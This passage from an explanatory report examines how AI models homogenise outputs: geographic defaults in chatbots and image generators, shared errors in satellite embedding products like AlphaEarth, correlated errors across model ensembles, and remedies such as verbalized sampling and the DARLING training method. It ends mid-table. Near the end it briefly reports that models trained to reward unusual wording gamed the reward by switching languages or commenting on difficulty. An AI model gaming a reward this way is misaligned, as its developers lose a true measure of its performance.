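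GPT-4o and DALL·E 3 both rewrite a request before drawing it, so a default could enter at either step. The researchers therefore also recorded the first landmark in each rewritten request, and found more variety there than in the pictures. For example, the Danube came first in 13 of the 60 rewritten requests but wasn't the main landmark in any picture. This doesn't prove that the image models discarded variety, because a request that mentions the Danube first may also mention the cathedral, and a building is easier to put in the foreground than a river.

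Rewriting might even add variety, since GPT Image 1 showed the cathedral less often when GPT-4o was involved. But the records don't separate GPT Image 1's pictures from those of GPT Image 1 Mini, which showed the cathedral only 19 times without GPT-4o.

### Do higher temperatures or newer models help?

Raising the temperature usually brings in more places. In their review, Liu and colleagues report that the effective number of places at order 1 typically rose with temperature across the 297 categories, in results from ten models, but they warn that accuracy may suffer. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature* (2026) found that higher temperatures made language models' answers to word association tests more varied but less typical of what people say. *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* found that models shared many favourite places across temperatures, so a higher temperature adds alternatives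 more readily than it replaces the favourite.

Janowicz and colleagues propose a measure of how strong a default is, based on the lowest temperature at which some other answer appears more often than a chosen threshold. The result depends on the threshold. At a temperature of 0.3, GPT-5.1 gave an answer other than Japan in 16 per cent of attempts, so the default has already broken if the threshold is 10 per cent, but not if it is 20 per cent.

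Temperature may also explain much of the surprising effect of rewording, because a setting as low as 0.3 exaggerates small differences between probabilities. If GPT-5.1's answer depended on a single draw between Japan and Canada, Japan's 84 per cent with one wording would correspond to about 62 per cent at a temperature of 1, and its 48 per cent with the other wording to about 49. The rewording would then have shifted the model's underlying preference by 13 percentage points, not 36. Janowicz and colleagues ask whether an intelligent system's answers should change like this when only the phrasing does. Perhaps they shouldn't, but a developer who sets a low temperature to get more consistent answers could make the change look much bigger.

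Newer models don't reliably produce a wider range of places. GPT-3.5 Turbo named a wider range than later GPT models, and *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* also found that less advanced models could produce more varied answers than the leading ones. Liu and colleagues infer that current training methods are likely to produce less geographically diverse models. In the Vienna results, however, variety fell from DALL·E 2 to GPT Image 1 and then rose with GPT Image 1.5, which doesn't fit a steady decline. GPT Image 1.5 and GPT-5.1 both date from late 2025, so these results may not hold for the models people use now.

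### A test by another research group

Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers and from OpenAI's models. *GeoDiv*, by Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), instead tested open-weight image models. It used FLUX.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 160,000 pictures of ten everyday things, such as houses, cars and cooking pots, in 16 countries. Each prompt named the country, so the study measured how much a model's pictures of Nigerian houses vary, for example, rather than whether it depicts Nigeria when no country is named.

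Language models wrote questions about each object and its background, such as whether a roof is flat or sloped, along with possible answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered them for every picture. In a check against human annotators, it agreed with the majority 86 per cent of the time. For each question, Basu and colleagues calculated the Hill number of order 1 and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

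score = (D₁ − 1)/(A − 1),

where A is the number of possible answers. If a question has five possible answers and the pictures have an effective number of 2.6, the score is 0.4.

The pictures scored 0.44 on average for the appearance of objects and 0.31 for backgrounds. Some defaults were extreme. In pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99 per cent of Egyptian houses were stone and 88 per cent of British ones were brick. Across all four models, 77 per cent of cars pictured in Nigeria were on dirt or gravel roads, while 85 per cent of those pictured in the United States were on paved ones.

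Unlike the Vienna study, GeoDiv compares the models' pictures with real photographs. The photographs come from GeoDE, a crowdsourced collection from many countries, and scored 0.60 for objects and 0.42 for backgrounds. The models' pictures are less varied than these photographs, but the gap is smaller than it would be against a perfect score of 1. GeoDE isn't a random sample of the world's houses and cars, so it is only an approximate standard.

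GeoDiv also supports the finding about newer models, but weakly. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest of the four, had the highest overall variety and FLUX.1 the lowest, though the researchers call the differences modest. FLUX.1's pictures looked polished almost everywhere, averaging 4.73, with very little variation, on a 1-to-5 scale of how well maintained things looked. This made countries such as India and Nigeria look less poor than they did in the other models' pictures, but FLUX.1's portrayal of them was also narrow.

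### Defaults, ignorance and contested borders

A model that always names Canada may still know a lot about Chad, and asking it about Chad would show whether it does. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Geographic Diversity of Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4's knowledge by removing the names from short encyclopedia descriptions and asking it to supply them. The text-only version recognised 38 per cent of 981 World Heritage Sites. By region, its success rate ranged from 28 per cent in the Arab States to 41 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, with Europe and North America at 36 per cent. Among the countries the paper lists with more than ten sites, the range was wider, from 7 per cent in Chile to 50 per cent in France.

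GPT-4 is now old, and the regional figures don't simply favour the West. But gaps also appear in other tests. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation of 20 language models in which error rates on World Bank statistics were 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for countries in North America.

More data about Chile could help a model recognise Chilean heritage sites, but wouldn't necessarily make it mention them unprompted. Another experiment shows that knowledge can go unused. Janowicz and colleagues asked five models to invent the 30 largest cities of an imaginary country with 60 million people. In many real countries, city sizes roughly follow a rule in which the second-largest city has half the population of the largest, the third-largest has a third, and so on. The models readily explained this rule when asked, but only two of the 25 lists came close to following it,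 and in every list the cities' combined population exceeded the country's 60 million.

A lack of information about a place can still affect how a model presents it. Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze*, used 20.3 million queries to study how ChatGPT represents countries, cities and neighbourhoods. They found that ChatGPT tends to rank countries higher when it has more information about them, according to Euronews (2026). The queries were all in English, so the rankings might differ in other languages. Unlike a missing mention, a poor ranking occurs even when the user has asked about the place by name.

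Someone who asks for a map of Kashmir needs to know that India and Pakistan dispute its borders. A model that drew India's version half the time and Pakistan's the other half would have an effective number of 2, the highest possible with two versions, but every user would get a one-sided map. It would be better to give everyone the same map with the dispute marked. None of the experiments above tests contested borders, so the variety in their results doesn't show whether models take sides.

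### What should the mix of places be?

Liu and colleagues suggest defining geographic bias as a systematic departure from a reference distribution, which sets how often each place should appear. Choosing that distribution is difficult. If all 193 United Nations members should be equally likely, the effective number of countries should be 193. If countries should appear in proportion to their populations, it should be only about 14 at order 2, because more than a third of the world's people live in India and China. A third option is to match the answers people give when asked to name a country, which would probably favour their own country and its neighbours.

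For countries, the choice of standard hardly affects the conclusion. Japan has about 1.5 per cent of the world's population, and it is hard to think of a sensible standard by which it should make up 84 per cent of the answers. The same is true of Brazil at 95 per cent.

Vienna is a less clear case. Liu and colleagues concede that the result is "not surprising", because people also commonly associate a city with its central landmarks. They didn't ask any people to picture Vienna, so we don't know how often the cathedral would come up. If 30 people each described the city, 18 might well start with the cathedral, but it would be more surprising if 29 did. The criticism of GPT Image 1 is therefore stronger than that of GPT Image 1.5, and a small survey would help to settle both.

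The results of a survey would depend on who was asked, though. Tourists might mention Schönbrunn Palace more often than residents, who might mention a market or a housing estate. Liu and colleagues point out that the pictures omitted the Musikverein, the home of the New Year's Concert, but a list of famous buildings also reflects only one idea of what Vienna looks like.

The same choice arises when GeoDiv measures wealth. On a scale from 1 to 5, pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, and pictures of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. Some of this difference is accurate, since the countries do differ in wealth. Basu and colleagues considered whether pictures of every country should ideally look affluent or cover the full range of conditions, and chose the full range for inclusivity. But their score is highest when luxury and severe poverty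 are as common as each level in between, which isn't true of any country.

Even official statistics may not provide a fair standard. Janowicz and colleagues had GPT-4o invent residents of Los Angeles in eight runs, then gave each list to a new session and asked which of them, as characters in a planned crime novel, had criminal records. Fewer than 6 per cent of those chosen were White, compared with about 27 per cent of all the invented residents. The researchers compared the result with police arrest figures but caution that those figures are racially biased. They didn't control for age or other characteristics, and say the result isn't evidence of racial bias. Census data would be a reasonable standard for the list of residents, but a novelist doesn't have to match either the census or the arrest figures.

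The right mix also depends on what the picture is for. A tourist brochure may need the cathedral, but planners in Vienna are also starting to use image generators to involve residents in decisions about the city. Someone who wants to show what a new square in an outer district could look like has little use for the cathedral.

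## Could geospatial foundation models make maps of the Earth more alike?

Satellite maps can affect what governments do, since agencies and aid organisations use them to estimate harvests, look for illegal logging and plan for floods. Some researchers now make such maps with geospatial foundation models, which learn from satellite images and other location data much as language models learn from text. If many maps came to depend on one of these models, they could repeat the same mistakes, and comparing the maps would not reveal them because the maps would agree. For now this is mostly a possibility. The field has many models and no clear leader, and the evidence about shared mistakes is indirect.

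### How the models learn from satellite images

A single satellite image is a poor guide to what is growing in a field, because crops such as maize and wheat may look the same on one day. They turn green and bare at different times, so a year of images usually separates them. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph places on the equator about every five days in visible and infrared light, and Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud. The American Landsat 8 and 9 together pass over the same place every eight days.

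Images are plentiful, but labels are scarce because somebody has to visit the field or study the image to find out what is there. Self-supervised learning lets a model learn from unlabelled images. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Cazares, 2026) describes a common version called masked autoencoding. The training software hides patches of an image, the main part of the model turns the visible patches into embeddings, and a second part tries to fill in the hidden patches. After training, the developer discards the second part. A user who wants to map burned forest, for instance, attaches a new final part and trains it on a small set of labelled images, often adjusting the rest of the model too.

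The developer can also run the finished model over the whole land surface and publish the embeddings, a list of numbers for each patch of land. Users can then download these without running the model. Fang, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings as Products*, stress the difference between a model and such a product, since a product is limited to the images and dates its makers used.

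Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations is a prominent example. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (*AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025) trained it on about 3 billion observations from some 5 million sites, each 1.28 kilometres square. The model compresses roughly a year of images into 64 numbers for every 10-metre pixel. Small networks then predict other data from those numbers, including satellite images left out of the input and measurements that the model never receives as input, such as tree height, monthly rainfall and ground elevation.

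Clouds and gaps in satellite coverage shouldn't change a place's embedding, so the developers also run a second copy of the model with some of the images missing. If u and s are the two embeddings, each scaled to length 1, the training adds a penalty of

(1 − u·s)/2.

The penalty is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. It trains the model to represent the land rather than the quirks of a particular set of images.

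### From embeddings to a crop map

Suppose an agronomist in Senegal wants to map groundnut and millet. She visits 400 fields and records the crop in each. She then looks up the AlphaEarth embedding for each field, trains a simple classifier to predict the crop from the embedding's 64 numbers, and applies it to every pixel in the region. This takes very little computing power. In *Better Together*, Van der Plas, Bakermans and colleagues (2026) ran all their tests of such embeddings on a laptop in under ten minutes.

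The agronomist chooses the crops, the fields and the classifier. Google DeepMind has already made several other choices for her.

| Choice | AlphaEarth's published embeddings | Possible effect on her map |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel size | 10 metres | Many pixels in a field 15 metres wide also contain part of a neighbouring field |
| Period | One embedding per year | Two crops grown one after the other share an embedding |
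| Sensors | Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 and Landsat | A difference that these satellites don't record can't appear |
| Dimensions | 64 numbers | A distinction that did little to help the training may be lost |

Some of these limits come from the product, not the model. AlphaEarth can produce embeddings for any period, such as the growing season alone, but Google has released only the yearly layers, not the model. The developers also used just five of Sentinel-2's 13 bands, because each extra band needed more storage. They left out the "red edge" bands, between visible red and infrared, which researchers often use to study vegetation.

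Google DeepMind also chose the locations used to train the model. Nearly a quarter of the sites are places with a Wikipedia article or a record of a plant or animal. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that these sites cluster in populated areas, and McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler (2025), in *Trust in foundation models and GenAI*, note that people collect most biodiversity records in certain regions and near transport routes. To balance this, Brown and colleagues drew most of the other sites from 846 ecological regions, aiming for 10,000 sites in each region, whatever its size. The training sites are therefore probably spread much more evenly than the places people write about online.

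The data that the model learned to reproduce cover the world less evenly. One source is a land cover map with 16 classes that exists only for the United States, and the Wikipedia articles were all in English. Including the American map generally improved the test results, but eight of the 15 tests used data only from the United States or Canada. Two covered Europe, two covered parts of Africa, and three were global.

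AlphaEarth's errors in these tests were about 24 per cent smaller on average than those of the next-best method. It had a clear advantage in all 11 classification tests except the mapping of crops in Ethiopia. This exception could matter for Senegal, where farms are also often small. *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (2026) found that embeddings from another model, TESSERA, worked best there. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that AlphaEarth's many data sources and its use of the surrounding area may "blur" both a crop's growth pattern and the edges of fields.

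Small farms aren't a problem everywhere. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) used data from five American counties and from small farms in northern India, and concluded that the embeddings suited crop mapping within a region. The main weakness was that classifiers trained in one region worked less well in another. Our agronomist avoids that problem by collecting her own labels, but those labels can't restore information missing from the embeddings.

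### How TESSERA, Prithvi and Clay differ

Users who don't like Google DeepMind's choices can turn to TESSERA from the University of Cambridge, Prithvi from IBM and NASA, or Clay from the non-profit Clay Foundation. The table combines information from Fang and colleagues and from Cazares.

| | AlphaEarth | TESSERA | Prithvi-EO-2.0 | Clay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users run the model themselves? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
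| Ready-made embeddings | Global, yearly | Yearly, with gaps in coverage | Not among the products surveyed | Partial coverage |
| Area per ready-made embedding | 10-metre pixel | 10-metre pixel | – | Patch about 5 km across |
| Numbers per embedding | 64 | 128 | – | 768 |
| Images used in training | Sentinel-1 and 2, Landsat, plus radar from a Japanese satellite | Sentinel-1 and 2 | Landsat and Sentinel-2, matched at 30 metres | Several satellites and aerial photographs |

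The models also learned in different ways. Prithvi and Clay learned by filling in hidden parts of images. TESSERA learned to produce similar embeddings from two samples of observations of the same pixel, while limiting how much the numbers in each embedding repeat the same information. It uses only each pixel's own history, whereas AlphaEarth also uses the surrounding area.

The most important difference for homogenisation may be what users can change. They can fine-tune the whole of Prithvi or Clay on local images, but users who have only AlphaEarth's embeddings can only train a small model on top of them. In tests by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, that approach led to more shared failures than full fine-tuning. Those tests used photographs and text, so the result may not hold for satellite data.

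### When two maps agree

Suppose the embeddings for groundnut and cowpea fields in Senegal are almost identical. The agriculture ministry and a charity each use them to make a crop map, with their own field visits and different classifiers. Neither classifier can reliably tell the two crops apart, so both maps may show groundnuts where farmers are growing cowpeas. A journalist who compares the maps may take their agreement as confirmation, although both relied on the same embeddings.

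A simple case shows how much this can matter. Two maps mark each pixel as crop or not crop, and each map is wrong on a share p of the pixels. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share on which both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two maps are each wrong on 10 per cent of pixels, both are wrong on 1 per cent of pixels when their errors are independent, and on 5.5 per cent when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

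| Correlation between errors | Both maps wrong | Maps agree | Share of agreed pixels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

As the maps' errors become more correlated, the maps agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Someone who trusted every pixel on which two maps agreed would be wrong on about one pixel in 82 if the errors were independent, and about one in 17 if the correlation were 0.5.

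Adding more maps doesn't solve the problem. If n maps each estimate a quantity, such as the weight of wood in a forest, with the same error variance σ² and the same correlation between every pair, the error variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As n grows, this falls towards ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand maps are therefore no better than two independent ones.

Maps can also have correlated errors without sharing a model. All seven embedding products that Fang and colleagues surveyed use images from Sentinel-1 or Sentinel-2, so a cloudy season or a broken satellite can affect several at once. Map makers also reuse each other's labels. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), a study of farmland in Maine, used labels from an existing map with 30-metre pixels to train classifiers on 10-metre embeddings. This can carry the older map's errors into the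 new one, especially along the edges of fields.

This makes it hard to find an independent check. Someone who makes a map of the United States with AlphaEarth might compare it with the official land cover map, but AlphaEarth learned partly from that map. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11 environmental researchers. One who had used AlphaEarth complained that it was hard to find good training data that didn't already rely on satellite images, since data that did might have gone into the model.

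The more reliable check is to sample points at random across the mapped area and find out what is there. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) recommends this for any map, with a known chance of selection for every point. It also warns that within a single map, the neighbours of a wrong pixel are more likely to be wrong too. An analyst who treats these errors as independent will badly underestimate the uncertainty of a total such as the area of cropland. This is a separate problem from two maps being wrong in the same place, and a pair of maps can have both.

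Researchers could use the same random points to measure shared errors. They would mark where each map was wrong and compare three pairs of maps: two built on the same embeddings, two built on different embeddings, and two built without any foundation model. This may not have been done yet. The Maine study used 385 points that people had checked by eye, including 61 on farmland, to assess its own map, not to find errors it shared with other maps.

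### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The closest available evidence compares embeddings and test scores. Van der Plas and colleagues compared the embeddings of AlphaEarth, TESSERA and two other models, GeoCLIP and SatCLIP, for 8,901 places around the world, using two measures of similarity that run from 0 to 1. One measure gives all patterns in the embeddings equal weight, and every pair of models scored between 0.18 and 0.44. The other gives more weight to the strongest patterns, and the pairs scored between 0.42 and 0.60. The models therefore seem more alike in their broad picture of the Earth than in the details.

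To test whether the differences between embeddings are useful information or just noise, van der Plas and colleagues joined the embeddings and checked whether they predicted better than the best single model. They did on four of six tasks. For land cover, AlphaEarth alone explained 71.1 per cent of the variation, TESSERA 70.6 per cent, and the two together 76.7 per cent, which closes about 19 per cent of the gap between AlphaEarth and a perfect score. For the amount of plant material above ground, adding TESSERA to AlphaEarth did not improve predictions.

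These scores also give a rough minimum for the correlation, ρ, between the two models' errors. AlphaEarth and TESSERA each leave about 29 per cent of the variation in land cover unexplained, so the average of their predictions would leave 29 × (1 + ρ)/2 per cent unexplained. A regression on both sets of embeddings should do at least as well as this simple average, and it leaves 23.3 per cent. So (1 + ρ)/2 must be at least about 0.8, which means ρ is about 0.6 or more.

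That is a high figure for two models from different developers, but it doesn't show that the models share a flaw. The land cover data come from Dynamic World, a map that software produces from Sentinel-2 images, and that map contains errors. Some of what AlphaEarth and TESSERA both fail to predict may be random mistakes in Dynamic World, or details that no yearly summary could capture. The same difficulty arises with job applicants and exam questions, because some cases are hard for any model. Two maps that use the same embeddings would probably overlap more, but these tests don't measure how much more.

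The crop results suggest a weakness in the tests. The best single model was GeoCLIP, which receives a place's coordinates but no satellite image. It identified 61.6 per cent of crops correctly, compared with 60.0 per cent for AlphaEarth and 56.5 per cent for TESSERA. Van der Plas and colleagues divided the places into training and test sets at random, so many test fields probably had a training field nearby. A model can then do well by learning which crops are common in an area, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do somewhere new.

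*Towards Consistent Geospatial Representations* (Ouaknine and Rolnick, 2026) compared five other models, including Prithvi, on 11 datasets. The average similarity between two models' embeddings ranged from 0.26 to 0.83, on a scale like those above. Similarity poorly predicted whether combining two models would help. On a flood dataset, combining a pair with a similarity of 0.36 helped about as much as combining a pair with a similarity of 0.70. Two models can be alike overall and still differ in the details that matter for a task, so measuring similarity can't replace directly counting the errors they share.

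One of the datasets, made up of images of small farms, does suggest a common weakness. The score measures how well the predicted areas overlap with the real ones, with 100 as a perfect match. The five foundation models, with their parameters frozen, scored between 23 and 28, while an ordinary network trained from scratch scored 45. The low scores don't prove that the foundation models got the same pixels wrong, but switching from one of them to another would not have solved the problem.

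### Is one model becoming the standard?

Maps can share a model's errors on a large scale only if many people use that model. Research on geospatial models varies widely. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, examined 152 papers published from 2019 to 2025. Of the 126 that named their training data, 94 used a combination that no other paper used, and the most popular dataset appeared in only nine. In language research in 2021, by contrast, nearly all the leading systems were adaptations of a few models.

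The training datasets may be less varied than they look, because many contain images from the same satellites. Corley and colleagues point out that dozens of collections overlap, and that nobody can tell from the papers by how much. Two models with different lists of training data can still have learned from many of the same images.

Researchers also can't agree on which model is best, because they rarely run the same tests. The 152 papers used 401 benchmarks, and about a third of the papers that reported results used none of the ten most popular. When two or more papers reported the same model on the same test, 47 of 252 results differed by at least 5 percentage points. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, the model CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. Ouaknine and Rolnick reran their tests under consistent conditions and still found no overall winner. TerraMind had the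 best average of their five models, but among nine methods it ranked first or second on four datasets and sixth or seventh on four others.

Uncertainty about which model is most accurate may slow the rise of a standard model, but it could also help one, because users may choose whichever is easiest to use. In December 2025, Fang and colleagues found seven sets of ready-made embeddings, spread over several websites and in incompatible formats. Four described whole patches of land, from 320 metres to many kilometres across, which is too coarse for mapping fields. Of the three with 10-metre pixels, one covered only Togo and another, TESSERA, had gaps, so AlphaEarth was the only complete set suitable for mapping fields. The choice has since widened a little, as TESSERA had a global layer for 2024 by the time of van der Plas and colleagues' study in May 2026.

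Young and colleagues assessed how easy 89 models are to use and found that nearly a third offered only source code. Corley and colleagues similarly found that 39 per cent of papers released no trained model. In Young and colleagues' small survey, four researchers preferred a model built into a platform such as Google Earth Engine, three preferred files of embeddings, and two preferred source code. AlphaEarth's embeddings are already in Earth Engine. Most users could therefore end up on one or two of the 89 models, just as Hugging Face hosts many language models but only a few are very popular.

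None of these studies counts the maps people have made with each model, so they can't show how concentrated use is. They do show that developers haven't converged on one design, and that someone with the time and skill to compare models has alternatives.

New methods could reduce that variety. Ouaknine and Rolnick trained a single model to imitate all five models they had compared. Their best version tied with TerraMind for average rank and was more consistent across datasets. But it did worst relative to the others where one model was clearly better than the rest, trailing the best by 4 to 14.5 points. A popular model of this kind would spread the combined strengths of the models it imitated, but without some of what only one of them had learned.

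### Can one model suit every place?

Some geographers doubt that a single model could represent the whole world well. Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *GeoFM*, argue that geography depends on local context in a way that many other subjects don't, since what counts as true or desirable can vary with culture, politics and time. They say current foundation models handle conflicting perspectives poorly, such as those on Kashmir's borders, and call for "pluralistic" models that can represent several views.

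This argument applies more directly to chatbots than to satellite embeddings. AlphaEarth doesn't draw borders, and the light a field reflects doesn't depend on who owns it. But context matters when someone classifies the land. Whether scattered trees count as forest, or a fallow field as farmland, depends on the definition, and official definitions differ. An agronomist who trains her own classifier can use a local definition if the embeddings separate the categories in that definition.

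Janowicz and colleagues also point out that collecting more data may not help as much as it does with text. Nearby places tend to be alike, so a denser sample of a well-studied region adds less new information than its size suggests. Some other regions and subjects have hardly any data. Ranjan and Tamaskar (2026), in *Geography, as the Grammar of Geospatial Models*, add that a model can cover the whole world and still favour regions with plenty of data, common types of land cover or the definitions of particular institutions. They propose a federation of specialist models for subjects such as land, oceans, wildlife and economies, which would refer to the same places without forcing everything into one representation.

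These are good reasons to think a universal model would serve some places badly, but they aren't evidence that people will avoid one. People may still prefer a free model that is slightly wrong about Senegal to a better one that somebody has to build. Janowicz and colleagues expect that the next big advances may be too expensive for a single research team or university, and they favour large international collaborations. Those could bring in more local knowledge, but they might also produce fewer models.

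### What weather forecasting suggests

AI weather forecasting is further along, and its developers have relied heavily on one dataset. Young and colleagues describe weather and climate foundation models as performing about as well as traditional forecasting with a fraction of the computing. Early models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's FourCastNet all learned from ERA5, a record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre produces ERA5 by combining observations with a physical model of the atmosphere to estimate conditions everywhere, including places with no weather station.

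Models with different designs can therefore learn the same errors. ERA5's grid points are about 31 kilometres apart, too far to capture the strongest winds near the centre of a hurricane. Every model that reproduces ERA5 perfectly will make those winds too weak. AlphaEarth, a land-mapping model, also learned to reconstruct monthly temperature and rainfall from a version of ERA5.

Forecasters still compare and combine several models, including traditional ones that calculate the weather from physical equations. This helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ, and the formula for averaging maps applies here too. Knowing that two models share training data isn't enough to determine how strongly their errors correlate. To estimate the effect of shared data, researchers could test whether the errors of two AI models trained on ERA5 correlate more strongly than those of one AI model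 and one physical model, using forecasts for the same days. They would also have to vary the starting conditions, because two forecasts that start from the same mistaken estimate of today's weather will share some errors even if their models were trained on different data.

Weather forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, and they can repeat the comparison thousands of times a year. But a crop map may go years without a proper check on the ground, and by then farmers may have planted a different crop.

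## What reduces homogenisation, and at what cost?

Users, developers, institutions and governments can all reduce homogenisation, but at different scales. A better prompt changes one person's answers, while a change in training changes the default for everyone who uses the model. Most remedies lower quality or accuracy, or cost money. Most experiments measure only whether one model repeats itself less.

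### What users can do with a prompt

The simplest remedy is to make the choice yourself, for instance by telling the model that the wedding is Hindu. 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports scientists' advice to describe your cultural background or writing style in the prompt, but gives no figures for how much this helps. Adding these details takes only a sentence or two, but you have to notice that there is a choice to make.

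Users can also ask for several answers at once, perhaps five, with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues propose this method, called verbalized sampling, as a remedy for typicality bias. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but a model asked for a range of jokes gives a range because that is the most typical reply to the request. When they asked for a US state, models kept naming California and Texas, but when they asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet's figures came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Users who want less obvious answers can ask only for those with a probability below 10 per cent.

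In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting produced three stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves a cold bed. Verbalized sampling produced one about an email from an old friend, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

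Part of the benefit comes from asking for a list. People rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list brought nearly all of the improvement, while for stories the improvement came from adding the probabilities. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. In larger models, versions in which the model reasons first or adds more answers over several turns avoided this loss. The user also has to pay for five answers and read them.

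Offering people five answers makes a group's work more varied only if they choose different ones. If everyone keeps the most probable answer, little changes. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by writers who could request five ideas were almost as alike as stories by writers who could request one. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* adds that methods for varying a small set of answers start to repeat answers during a long search, or offer everyone the same type of creativity. It proposes a new way of generating text instead.

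On its own, raising the temperature seldom changes a model's most common answer, but it works in combination with verbalized sampling. Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that verbalized sampling balanced variety and quality better than ordinary requests did.

### Does it help to ask several models?

Asking several models can bring in more ideas, but only if the user picks the right models for the question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, collected 50 answers to each question from each of 18 open-weight models. They scored each model by adding up the quality scores of its distinct answers and dividing the total by the highest that 50 answers could reach. For example, suppose a model gives four metaphors for time, each scored out of 10: a river (8), the same river again, a thief (6) and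 some nonsense (1). The repeated river adds nothing, so the model gets 15 out of 40, or 37.5 per cent.

Liu and colleagues trained a "router", a small program that predicts from each question which model will do best. On requests taken from real chats, the router scored 26.3 per cent, compared with 23.8 for the best single model and 18.1 for choosing a model at random. Always choosing the best model for each question would have scored 33.0. On another set of questions, splitting the 50 answers between the two best models scored 45.6 per cent, slightly worse than the 47.0 for the best model alone.

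The best single model on the real requests was a version of OLMo 2 with only a billion parameters. About 43 of its 50 answers were different, but their average quality was 3.0, compared with 4.5 when the best model for each question answered it. A user who wants one good answer would probably choose another model.

Asking several models is less useful for catching mistakes, because models often make the same ones. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the limit for true-or-false questions. In their model, whether an answer is right depends partly on luck that all the models share, U, and partly on each model's own luck, ξ. A model with error rate ε gets a question wrong when

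√ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ < Φ⁻¹(ε),

where U and ξ follow standard bell curves, Φ is the cumulative probability of such a curve, and ρ is the correlation between the models' total luck. In a very large group the models' own luck cancels out, so the majority is wrong whenever √ρ U is below Φ⁻¹(ε). The error rate therefore never falls below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ).

For models that are each right 80 per cent of the time, the limits are:

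| Correlation ρ | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 11.7% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models removes less than half of the errors.

Choosing models that differ can help, even if some are weaker. Turkmen and colleagues describe a medical question that a group of mostly GPT models got wrong, although its members were right 81 per cent of the time on average. A group of models from four developers, which averaged 72 per cent, got it right. If errors were independent, picking the most accurate models would always be best.

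Combining models can bring no gain. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that no combination did significantly better than one fine-tuned GPT-4o. The fine-tuned GPT-4o and a Llama model were good and bad at almost the same types of correction. Shared errors are also a problem when one model marks another's work, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* points out.

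A person who can check the answers may still benefit from asking several models, because for almost every question, at least one of the 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* was right. A lawyer could look up the statute when the models disagree, but agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

### Can developers train models to be more varied?

Reinforcement learning usually makes high-scoring answers more likely, however similar they are to one another. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that also rewards answers for being different. The model writes eight answers to a request, and a classifier trained on human judgements groups those that mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from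 it in meaning.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each pun differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3, while the remaining jokes each score 1. The reward is quality multiplied by diversity. If the puns have a quality of 9 and the others 7, the puns get a reward of 6 and the others 7, so training favours the slightly weaker but less common jokes. A unique joke of very low quality still gets a very low reward.

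Li and colleagues used DARLING to train two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real chats. Before training, the larger model was asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet and answered Amazon every time. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. For the smaller model, DARLING mainly prevented a loss of variety. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut the average number of different answers on a standard test from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING raised it slightly to 5.49.

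Variety also helped with competition mathematics. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, DARLING raised the share of problems that two Qwen models solved at the first attempt by 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points, and the share they solved at least once in 128 attempts by 7.6 and 10.2 points. These gains depended on measuring differences in meaning. When the researchers rewarded unusual sequences of words instead, models earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

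Two later studies retrained models with DARLING and got weaker results. Both were introducing competing methods.

| Test | Starting model | Variety | Quality |
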